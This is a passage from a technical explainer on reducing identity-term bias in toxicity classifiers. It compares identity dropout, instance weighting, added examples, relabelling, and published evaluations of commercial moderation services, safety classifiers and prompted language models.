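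Real test sets are often this small. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, used 20,000 test comments from the collection that Borkan and colleagues released. Only 83 counted as comments about Jewish people, 129 about gay or lesbian people and 146 about black people. Four of the eight groups had fewer than 50 toxic comments, too few for a stable BNSP AUC. With 40 toxic comments and a recall of 80%, the margin of error is 12 points. Checking a two-point limit for a single group would take about 1,500 toxic comments, so the limit has to apply to all identity comments together, with a looser one for each group. A larger test set from the same source, which *MAFIA* (2024) describes, has 835 comments about Jewish people and 1,065 about gay or lesbian people.

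A developer who doesn't know the error rate in advance can use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any rate. To estimate a rate to within ε with 95% confidence, it requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

comments. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) uses it to arrive at 184 examples for a margin of 10 points. A margin of 5 points takes four times as many. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different inequality. To establish with 95% confidence that a program is 5% more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes, one would need 3.8 times as many sentences as in WinoBias, then the largest test set for that purpose.

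Testing all dropout rates on the same comments makes differences between them easier to detect. Suppose one classifier flags 10 of 100 harmless comments and another flags 6. If they were tested on separate sets of comments, the margin of error for the 4-point difference would be 7.5 points. If they were tested on the same comments, and only the first classifier flagged five of them and only the second flagged one, the margin would be 4.7 points. Even a carefully matched test may find few clear differences. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, only three of the 28 combinations of group and model showed a clear difference in missed hate speech.

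Choosing by the worst subgroup is also difficult because a group may look worst only by chance. If nine groups all have a true false positive rate of 10% and 100 harmless comments each, the highest measured rate will be about 15% on average. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found a related problem with images. When there were many groups, tuning for the average of the three worst groups gave better results for the worst group than tuning for that group directly. That average is a sensible substitute in step 4 if the list covers many identities and most have few comments.

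The size of the smallest group also limits how fast a website can learn from live use. Kher and colleagues study a system that tries several classifiers on incoming cases and gradually settles on the best. Their upper bound on the system's total loss while it learns contains terms proportional to 1/π, where π is the smallest group's share of the cases. This factor is 2 for two groups of equal size, but 241 if the smallest group has 83 of 20,000 comments.

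### Different rates for different terms

Since "gay" is far more skewed in the Wikipedia comments than "heterosexual", a developer might want to hide it more often. With a shared placeholder, this has a side effect. If $n_t$ comments contain the term t, a share $r_t$ of them are toxic and the program hides the term at rate $p_t$, an ideal learner gives the placeholder the score

$$\frac{\sum_t p_t\,n_t\,r_t}{\sum_t p_t\,n_t}$$

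In the earlier example of 800 comments with "gay" (70% toxic) and 200 with "straight" (20% toxic), 60% of the comments containing the placeholder are toxic if both terms are dropped at the same rate. This share rises to 66% if the rates are 0.75 for "gay" and 0.25 for "straight", and falls to 49% if those rates are reversed. Hiding the most skewed terms most often therefore makes the placeholder a stronger sign of abuse, which weakens the pressure on the network to learn from the other words. Deleting the terms instead of replacing them avoids this side effect.

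Rare terms are a better reason for separate rates. If a term occurs in 40 training comments and p is 0.9, it remains in the network's input only about four times per epoch. That is little training on a word that will not be dropped when the classifier is in use. A lower rate for rare terms avoids this.

Tuning a separate rate for each term is impractical. Six candidate rates for just ten terms give about 60 million combinations, and most terms have too few test comments to show which rate is better. A normal validation set can support at most about two groups of terms, each with its own rate. The closest published experiment, in which Panda and colleagues masked words at different rates, isn't encouraging either.

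### Rates that depend on the label

Identity dropout ignores the label when it decides whether to hide a term. If the program hides the term at rate $p_1$ in toxic comments and $p_0$ in harmless ones, the remaining visible comments have a different toxic share from the original data, and an ideal learner's score changes. For a text whose true toxic share is r, the new score s satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

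Deleting the term only from toxic comments can look very attractive. In the invented corpus of 10,000 comments, 600 of the 1,000 comments with the term are toxic. If the program deletes the term from 88.2% of these 600, about 71 toxic and 400 harmless comments still contain it. Then 15% of comments are toxic whether or not they contain the term, so the term by itself no longer predicts abuse.

But the deletion moves much of the signal to proxies. Suppose again that "parade" appears in half of the comments with the term and in 5% of the others. All 529 comments that lost their term are toxic, and about half of them contain "parade". An ideal learner would give a comment that mentions a parade but not the group a score of 0.43, compared with 0.10 without deletion and 0.28 with deletion at p = 0.5 regardless of label.

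A dedicated placeholder for hidden terms is worse because it appears only in toxic comments. The network can use it to classify 529 of the 1,500 toxic comments correctly without learning anything from their insults. The placeholder never appears when the classifier is in use, so what the network learned about it doesn't help.

Hiding terms only in harmless comments makes the bias worse, although it preserves the term in toxic comments, where it can be part of the abuse. With $p_1=0$ and $p_0=0.5$, 600 toxic and 200 harmless comments keep the term, and its score rises from 0.60 to 0.75. Klu and Sethi also make their treatment depend on the label, but they swap identity terms for others, and only where they don't expect the identity to affect the label. A swap leaves a real identity term in the text, so it doesn't create an artificial marker for one label.

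For an ideal learner, a developer can get the same scores for comments with a visible term more simply, by training the classifier as usual and then subtracting 2.14 from the log-odds of every comment that contains the term. This follows from the formula, because subtracting 2.14 from the log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.118, as in the deletion example. It doesn't move any signal to proxies. It also lowers the scores of real abuse, though the drop is smaller for a comment that is almost certainly toxic. A score of 0.60 falls to 0.15, and a score of 0.95 falls to 0.69.

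### Changing the rate during training

Because networks tend to learn easy signals first, the dropout rate may matter most early in training. A schedule could start with a high rate, so that the network first learns from the context, and then lower it, so that the network also learns when an identity term matters. If the rate falls evenly from 0.9 to 0 over ten epochs, it averages 0.45, and every comment appears in full at least once. At a constant rate of 0.9, 35% of the comments with one identity term would have that term dropped in all ten epochs.

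No published experiment appears to have tested a schedule that lowers the dropout rate on identity terms to 0, and it may not work, because the network trains on the original skewed data with every term visible in the last epochs and may learn the bias then. For an ideal learner, the schedule makes no difference as long as training sometimes leaves the terms visible. A schedule that raises the rate towards 1 has the opposite problem, because the network's other weights keep changing while it rarely receives the terms it will later have to score.

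The learning rate usually falls during training, so late changes in the dropout rate p have less effect than early ones. A developer who stops training early might also never reach the schedule's final rate. Any schedule therefore has to run to its end before the developer compares it with constant rates.

The dropout rate can also vary at random. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) leaves half of each training batch unmasked and draws a masking rate between 0 and 100% for each text in the other half. The method covers all words and was designed to make the model work with any amount of masking. Applied to identity terms, it would hide 25% of them on average. If a comment had three mentions, it would hide all three 12.5% of the time during training, as often as separate draws at a constant rate of 0.5. It would leave the whole comment visible 62.5% of the time, compared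 with 12.5% at the constant rate.

### Signs that the rate is too low or too high

The signs in this table are inferences from how the method works, and no experiment has tested them. Each sign compares either a classifier with the one trained at p = 0 or two versions of the same comments.

| Check on validation data | Rate may be too low | Rate may be too high |
|---|---|---|
| False positives in the worst subgroups | No change beyond the variation between seeds | Fewer, but recall breaks its limit |
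| Accuracy with terms visible and with terms hidden | Much lower with terms hidden | Lower with terms visible |
| False positives in comments without identity terms | No change | More, for example on plates that "belong in the kitchen" |
| Abuse that depends on the group, such as "That's so gay" | Caught as often as before | Missed more often |
| Variation between seeds in comments with identity terms | No change | Larger |

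The second row is the most direct check, because it shows whether the network can classify a comment from its context. Performance normally drops somewhat when the terms are hidden, since they are sometimes part of the abuse. If the classifier does better with the terms hidden, it has probably trained on too few complete comments, which can easily happen in short fine-tuning. If a comment contains a single identity term, the probability that the term is dropped in all of the first three epochs is 12.5% at p = 0.5, 42% at 0.75 and 73% at 0.9. In that case, training for more epochs may help more than lowering the rate.

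There may also be no rate below 1 that is clearly better than p = 0. The theory predicts this for an ideal learner, and it is plausible for a pre-trained network that already associates the terms with abuse. In that case, p = 0 is the best choice, because raising the rate would mostly reduce the number of complete comments the model trains on.

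## Choosing between identity dropout and other methods

If no dropout rate beats ordinary training, the developer needs another method, and the choice depends on what causes the errors. A classifier may flag harmless comments about gay people because its training data contain too few such comments, or because raters labeled harmless comments as toxic. In the second case, more data with the same wrong labels would not help. The developer can find out which cause matters more by rereading the comments that contain the term and are labeled toxic. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted 868 Wikipedia comments with "gay", 57.4% of them labeled toxic. At 20 seconds each, one person could reread those 500 or so comments in under three hours.

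### Adding or swapping examples

If the labels are right but the data are skewed, a developer can add harmless comments that contain the term, as Dixon and colleagues did with passages from Wikipedia articles. The number needed depends on the skew. In the earlier invented corpus, 800 comments contain "gay" (560 toxic), 200 contain "straight" (40 toxic) and 9,000 contain neither (900 toxic). To bring both terms down to the 10% toxic share of the other comments, the developer would have to add 4,800 harmless comments with "gay" and 200 with "straight". The new texts should resemble the comments that the classifier will score. Otherwise the network could learn that encyclopedia prose is harmless and still flag "gay" in ordinary comments.

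A developer who can't get new comments can swap identity terms in the existing ones. For every comment with "gay", the program adds a copy with "straight" and the same label, and vice versa. Each term then occurs in 1,000 comments, 600 of them toxic, so a model whose only input is the term would score both at 0.60. The scores are equal but still far above the 0.10 for comments with neither term. Swapping also gives some sentences, such as "That's so straight", the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues add that it can produce nonsense like "He gives birth" and becomes impractical with many groups.

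The results of swapping depend heavily on the word list. Wadhwa and colleagues added swapped, replaced and masked copies of their training texts together. On the Kaggle comments, the CTF gap hardly changed with their original list of ten term pairs, from 0.0084 to 0.0086, but fell to 0.0045 with their expanded list. On the forum posts, the gap fell from 0.067 to 0.057 with the original list and to 0.031 with the expanded one. The AUC there dropped from 0.828 to 0.816 and 0.806, respectively. The test used swaps from the expanded list, which favored the models trained with it. Wadhwa and colleagues did not test masked copies alone, so it is unclear how much masking contributed.

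### Instance weighting

Zhang and colleagues avoid new texts altogether and change how much each existing comment counts in training. They imagine an unprejudiced distribution Q, in which the label y is independent of the identity z, so that Q(y | z) = Q(y). The real data, with distribution P, are a selection from Q. The chance of selection may depend on a comment's label and identity but not on its other words, and the selection must leave the frequency of each identity unchanged. Bayes' rule then gives

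$$P(x,y,z)=Q(x,y,z)\,\frac{P(y\mid z)}{Q(y)}$$

where x is the text. Multiplying each comment's loss by the inverse of the last factor cancels the selection:

$$w=\frac{Q(y)}{P(y\mid z)},\qquad \mathbb{E}_P\left[w\,\ell(f(x),y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

In practice, they set Q(y) to the ordinary share of each label in the data. A random forest estimates P(y | z) from the identity terms and, for the two larger datasets, the length of the comment. Each comment's estimate comes from a forest that did not train on that comment. In the invented corpus, 15% of all comments are toxic, so the weights are:

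| Comment contains | Weight if toxic | Weight if harmless |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.15/0.70 = 0.21 | 0.85/0.30 = 2.83 |
| straight | 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 | 0.85/0.80 = 1.06 |
| Neither | 0.15/0.10 = 1.50 | 0.85/0.90 = 0.94 |

A harmless comment with "gay" now counts 13 times as much as a toxic one. After weighting, toxic comments make up 15% of the total weight in every row, so the terms alone no longer predict toxicity. Unlike deleting terms from toxic comments, weighting doesn't lead the classifier to rely on a proxy like "parade" instead, provided the proxy adds no information about toxicity once the term is known.

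The weights also lower the scores of real abuse. If 95% of the comments with a given text containing "gay" are toxic, an ideal learner trained with the weights would score that text at 0.59 instead of 0.95. The method also needs some harmless comments with each term. If every comment with a term is toxic, there are no harmless examples to weight, and if only two are harmless, the network may memorize them.

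Zhang and colleagues tested weighting on three datasets and averaged the results over ten training runs. The last two columns show the sum of the differences between each term's error rate and the overall rate on template sentences. The sums cover two genders for the tweets but 50 terms for the other datasets, so only rows from the same dataset are comparable.

| Data and method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, templates | False positive differences | False negative differences |
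|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist tweets, ordinary training | 0.920 | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| Sexist tweets, swapped copies | 0.911 | 0.651 | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Sexist tweets, weighting | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.057 | 0.086 |
| Wikipedia comments, ordinary training | 0.960 | 0.952 | 7.41 | 3.67 |
| Wikipedia comments, added examples | 0.959 | 0.960 | 5.29 | 3.07 |
| Wikipedia comments, weighting | 0.956 | 0.961 | 4.80 | 2.49 |
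| Forum comments, ordinary training | 0.928 | 0.993 | 3.09 | 3.32 |
| Forum comments, added examples | 0.928 | 0.999 | 0.18 | 3.11 |
| Forum comments, weighting | 0.922 | 0.999 | 0.09 | 2.54 |

Weighting made false positive rates about as equal as added examples did, and it needed no new texts. The overall false positive rate on the forum templates also fell from 3.5% to 0.1%, so weighting did not equalize the rates by raising them. AUC on ordinary test comments fell slightly. But the template sentences express toxicity in words other than the identity term, and Zhang and colleagues report no separate results for real comments about each group. Their experiments therefore don't show whether weighting makes a classifier miss more real abuse, as the formula implies it could.

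Weighting is a better first choice than identity dropout. Both methods require only labeled comments and a word list, but weighting changes the score that an ideal learner gives to a visible term. Its measured effects are also larger, although no published study appears to compare the two directly. In the Russian experiment on dropout, most of the improvement came from generated harmless comments rather than from dropout.

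### Correcting wrong labels

Neither weighting nor dropout corrects a wrong label. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared relabelling with methods that leave the labels unchanged. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on tweets from a collection of 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic ones. One of these methods trains the network together with a simple model that only counts suspicious words, so that the network gains less from relying on those words. The simple model is discarded after training. Other methods train on only a third of the data, for example the tweets that are hardest for a network to classify.

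On 602 test tweets with neutral identity terms, ordinary training had a false positive rate of 10.2%. Training with the simple model raised the rate to 11.2% when the word list included identity terms and 14.0% when it covered only swear words. Training on the hardest third of the tweets lowered the rate to 6.3% and kept the F1 score about the same. A random third gave 9.3%, so choosing hard tweets mattered more than using fewer of them. The easiest third gave 5.9%, although identity terms and toxic labels were more strongly correlated there than in the full data, so the strength of that correlation does not reliably predict how biased the classifier will be.

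The relabeling experiment concerned a dialect, not identity terms. Classifiers often flag harmless tweets in African American English, partly because raters mistake features of the dialect for rudeness. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-3 to rewrite tweets in this dialect that had been labeled toxic into English more typical of white Americans. If a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets. They checked 50 of the changes by hand and agreed with 84% of them.

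| Training data or method | False positives, African American English | Tweets flagged, white authors | Tweets flagged, African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| Simple model of dialect | 16.1% | 7.5% | 12.6% |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 6.9% | 10.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that relabelling works better than debiasing a model trained on biased data. Relabelling beat training on the hardest third of the data by only one percentage point in false positives, but it shrank the gap between authors from 5.4 points to 3.7, while training on the hardest third left it at 5.3. They caution against using the automatic rewriting in real systems because GPT-3 was probably trained on little African American English and can add toxic language.

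The automatic step also works only if a tweet and its rewritten version deserve the same label. Zhou and colleagues note that this fails for identity terms, because naming a different group changes what the sentence means. People, preferably including members of the group concerned, therefore have to reread the comments. They should also correct the test data, because otherwise a classifier that correctly passes "I am a gay man" will appear to have missed abuse.

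### Retraining on altered false alarms

A developer can also start from the classifier's own mistakes. Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *Debiasing by obfuscating with 007-classifiers promotes fairness in multi-community settings*, collect every harmless text that a classifier wrongly flags in the validation data. For each text, a program finds the word whose removal most changes a second classifier's confidence, replaces it with a random word, and repeats this until the second classifier changes its decision. They then add the altered texts to the training data as harmless examples for retraining the original classifier.

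They tested this with five networks, three datasets and four choices of second classifier, for 60 combinations. They grouped the tweets into four dialects, inferred by a program, as a rough stand-in for the writers' ethnicity. They measured bias as the false positive rate for the groups with high rates minus the rate for the other groups. A result counted as a success if bias fell by at least 4%, false positive rates did not rise for either set of groups, and F1 dropped by no more than 5%.

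By this standard, 48 of the 60 combinations succeeded, with an average reduction in bias of 8.2%. On the simplest network, all 12 succeeded, with reductions from 6.3% to 13.7%. On BERT-large, the biggest network, only about 60% did. Shrestha and Srinivasan suspect that BERT-large had too few false alarms to learn from, given its size. They also tried four other ways of changing the training data on the simplest network, and only one of 23 runs succeeded. Most of the other runs either reduced bias too little or increased errors for some group.

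The largest reduction, 13.7%, narrowed a gap of 19.0 percentage points only to 16.4. None of the comparison methods added the false alarms to the training data unchanged, with their correct harmless label, so the experiment doesn't show whether replacing words helped.

For identity terms, the replacement may be counterproductive. In "I am a gay man", the most influential word is probably "gay". If the program replaces it with "table", the network learns that "I am a table man" is harmless but gets no correction for the original sentence. Adding the original sentence to the training data with its correct label seems more promising, though Shrestha and Srinivasan didn't test this and studied only dialect bias. With either method, the validation comments influence training, so the final test requires fresh data.

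### What each method changes for a visible word

The table shows each method's scores on the invented corpus. As before, the model's only input is the identity term, so the scores are calculated for an ideal learner.

| Method | Needed besides labeled comments | Main extra cost | gay | straight | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Identity dropout with a placeholder | Word list | Possibly more epochs | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
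| Swapped copies | List of interchangeable terms | More texts to train on | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Instance weighting | Word list | A small model for the weights | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Added harmless examples | 5,000 new comments | Collecting and checking them | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Relabelling | People to reread 560 comments | A few hours' work | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last row assumes that people reread only the toxic comments with "gay" and find a quarter of those labels wrong. Logit pairing and penalties on a word's importance also leave the word in the classifier's input after training, but they can make training take much longer.

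In a real network, added examples have an advantage that these figures don't show, because the network can learn from new sentences how people use the term harmlessly. Weighting only gives more influence to the 240 harmless comments with "gay" already in the training data. If a developer can collect even a few hundred suitable comments, it makes sense to add them first and then use weights to correct the remaining skew.

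### Commercial moderation services

Classifiers in commercial use still make the error that identity dropout targets. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five moderation services with five million queries between March and August 2024. The table gives false alarms and then missed hate speech for two of the study's four datasets, each half hateful. The forum comments come from the collection Borkan and colleagues released. ToxiGen contains machine-written statements about social groups, and the hateful ones often use no slurs. The researchers also manually checked a sample of false alarms in ToxiGen and HateXplain, and the last column gives the share that were neutral sentences flagged because of an identity term.

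| Service | Forum comments | ToxiGen | Due to a neutral identity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% / 8.1% | 7.2% / 51.9% | 20% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% / 1.8% | 39.1% / 35.5% | 18% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% / 28.1% | 16.4% / 63.9% | 27% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% / 25.6% | 5.6% / 33.2% | 15% |
| Perspective | 3.3% / 20.9% | 1.2% / 75.4% | 6% |

OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen doesn't fit the 70.3% accuracy in the same table, which would imply a miss rate of about 54%. For these two datasets, Hartmann and colleagues used only texts that the raters agreed on, so error rates on ordinary comments may be higher.

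They also swapped identity terms for the names of dominant groups in about 26,000 template sentences and 9,000 pairs of real posts. "Gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than its counterpart, while terms under the broader label "LGBTQ+" scored only 0.05 higher. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased in this test. The training data may well explain the effect, since 85% of the HateXplain posts with neutral names for marginalized groups were labeled hate speech.

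The same services missed much of the hate speech that doesn't name its target group directly or refers to it in unusual words. In the manual check, between 19% and 28% of the missed texts were implicit hate speech. The classifiers seem to rely on identity terms both when they flag harmless texts and when they recognize abuse. More training on context could help with both errors, but only the provider can retrain the network. A customer can only adjust the threshold or switch to another service.

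### Dedicated safety classifiers and general models

Companies also sell or publish language models trained specifically to recognize unsafe content. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested four of these and six general language models on the same items from existing safety benchmarks. The first two columns of figures are averages across six benchmarks. The last two convert those averages to counts per 1,000 comments, assuming that 80 are harmful, as in the forum data, and that the error rates would be the same on these comments.

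| Model | Harmless flagged | Harmful missed | False alarms per 1,000 | Misses per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six general models, average | 32.9% | 18.2% | 303 | 15 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 34.5% | 44 | 28 |
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 121 | 9 |
| ShieldGemma | 3.8% | 50.2% | 35 | 40 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 172 | 13 |

Llama Guard 3 makes the fewest errors in this calculation if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, but WildGuard is the best choice if a miss is ten times as bad. WildGuard and Aegis each had an advantage because their training data overlap with one of the benchmarks.

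One benchmark was a ToxiGen sample that included 100 harmless statements about groups. Among the general models, OLMo-2-7B flagged 1% of these, Qwen2.5-7B 12%, Gemma-2-9B 33%, Mistral-7B 61% and Llama-3.1-8B 94%. Llama and Mistral both flagged a sentence in which the writer described coming out to their parents as hard and freeing. OLMo flagged the fewest harmless statements, but it also missed 72% of the toxic ones. These are mostly small, older models, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

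Such errors may not come from the identity term. Hu asked the models to choose between option A, "flag", and option B, "do not flag". On a different benchmark, swapping the letters lowered Llama's false alarm rate from 97% to 33%, so some of its errors on ToxiGen may reflect a preference for the first option. Hu also gives no results by group. A test for identity bias would have to change only the group name.

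The same problem affects *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), which tested three safety classifiers on sentences from the web. All three flagged mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people (38% and 22% for Llama Guard 3). Llama Guard 3 also flagged 30% of sentences that mention women and 19% of those that mention men. But the sentences about each group had different wording, and all of them had already triggered at least one filter for removing undesirable text from a language model's training data. One filter was a list of sexual words, which may appear at different rates in sentences about different groups. The study is a reason to test these classifiers for identity bias, but it can't isolate the effect of the identity term.

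### When only the group name changes

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* comes closest to isolating the effect of the name. In September 2026, its authors asked DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash to classify statements from HateCheck, a set of human-checked test sentences. They used 325 hateful and 96 harmless templates, each with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. If $e_{tg}$ is 1 when a model misclassifies template t for group g and 0 otherwise, the excess error is

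$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(e_{tg}-\frac16\sum_{h\ne g}e_{th}\right)$$

where T is either the hateful or the harmless templates. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) above 0.95. Hy4 and DeepSeek were the two that missed hate against women more often, with excess miss rates of 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. GLM had a smaller excess of 1.6 points, and MiniMax had no clear one. Hy4 also missed hate against immigrants more often, by 2.9 points.

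The differences in false positives between groups mostly disappeared when the groups were compared on identically worded statements. On all harmless statements about Black people, GLM had a false positive rate of 10.4%, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. On the shared templates, the rate for Black people was only 3.6 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people came from statements with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. A developer who compared only the overall rates might have blamed the neutral word "Black" for errors that other words caused.

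In most of these misses, Hy4's explanation described the statement as personal dislike, as with "I really can't stand women like you". DeepSeek's explanations were similar for 9 of its 16 missed templates, though an explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

Adding a definition of hate speech to the prompt can leave an existing gap in place and also create a new one. With HateCheck's definition, the excess for women fell only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically clear. The definition names sex but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Several of Hy4's explanations cited this omission as the reason for its answer.

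Hiding identity terms would not fix these misses. Identity dropout is meant to make a classifier rely less on a group's name, but here the classifier should give more weight to "women". With the word hidden, "I really can't stand [placeholder] like you" contains even less evidence that the writer means a group. Removing the terms entirely would make the classifier treat all seven versions the same, but it might miss them all. If a developer can train the model, a better remedy is to add hateful statements about women to the training data. Some of these can be made by swapping "women" into statements about other groups, which suits these templates because the correct label is the same for every group.

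Dropout is also impossible when a developer only prompts a model, because prompting does not change its weights. The developer can still replace identity terms in the prompt, but this amounts to full removal at inference with a model that was not trained on text with those terms removed.

Another option is to classify several versions of a comment, each naming a different group, and take the majority label. Hy4 missed about 1% of the hateful templates on average for the other six groups, so this would probably catch most of the hateful statements about women that it missed. The authors did not test this method, and it would take seven queries instead of one. It would also fail on "That's so gay", because the versions naming other groups are harmless.

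### A decision table

The recommendations below draw on the experiments and the calculations for an ideal learner. Any change should still pass a test on new comments that mention the group.

| Error | Network trained from scratch | Fine-tuned pre-trained network | Commercial service or prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags harmless mentions, training labels correct | Add harmless examples or use weighting, then try identity dropout as an extra | Add harmless examples, or try weighting or logit pairing; dropout is less promising | Adjust the threshold or change the model |
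| Flags harmless mentions, training labels wrong | Relabel training and test data | Relabel training and test data | Correct the test labels, then compare models |
| Misses abuse of one group | Add labeled abuse of that group and keep its name visible | Add labeled abuse of that group and keep its name visible | Try a vote over swapped versions, or change the model |
| Flags reclaimed slurs or quoted abuse | Add labeled examples of these uses | Add labeled examples of these uses | Send these comments to a moderator |
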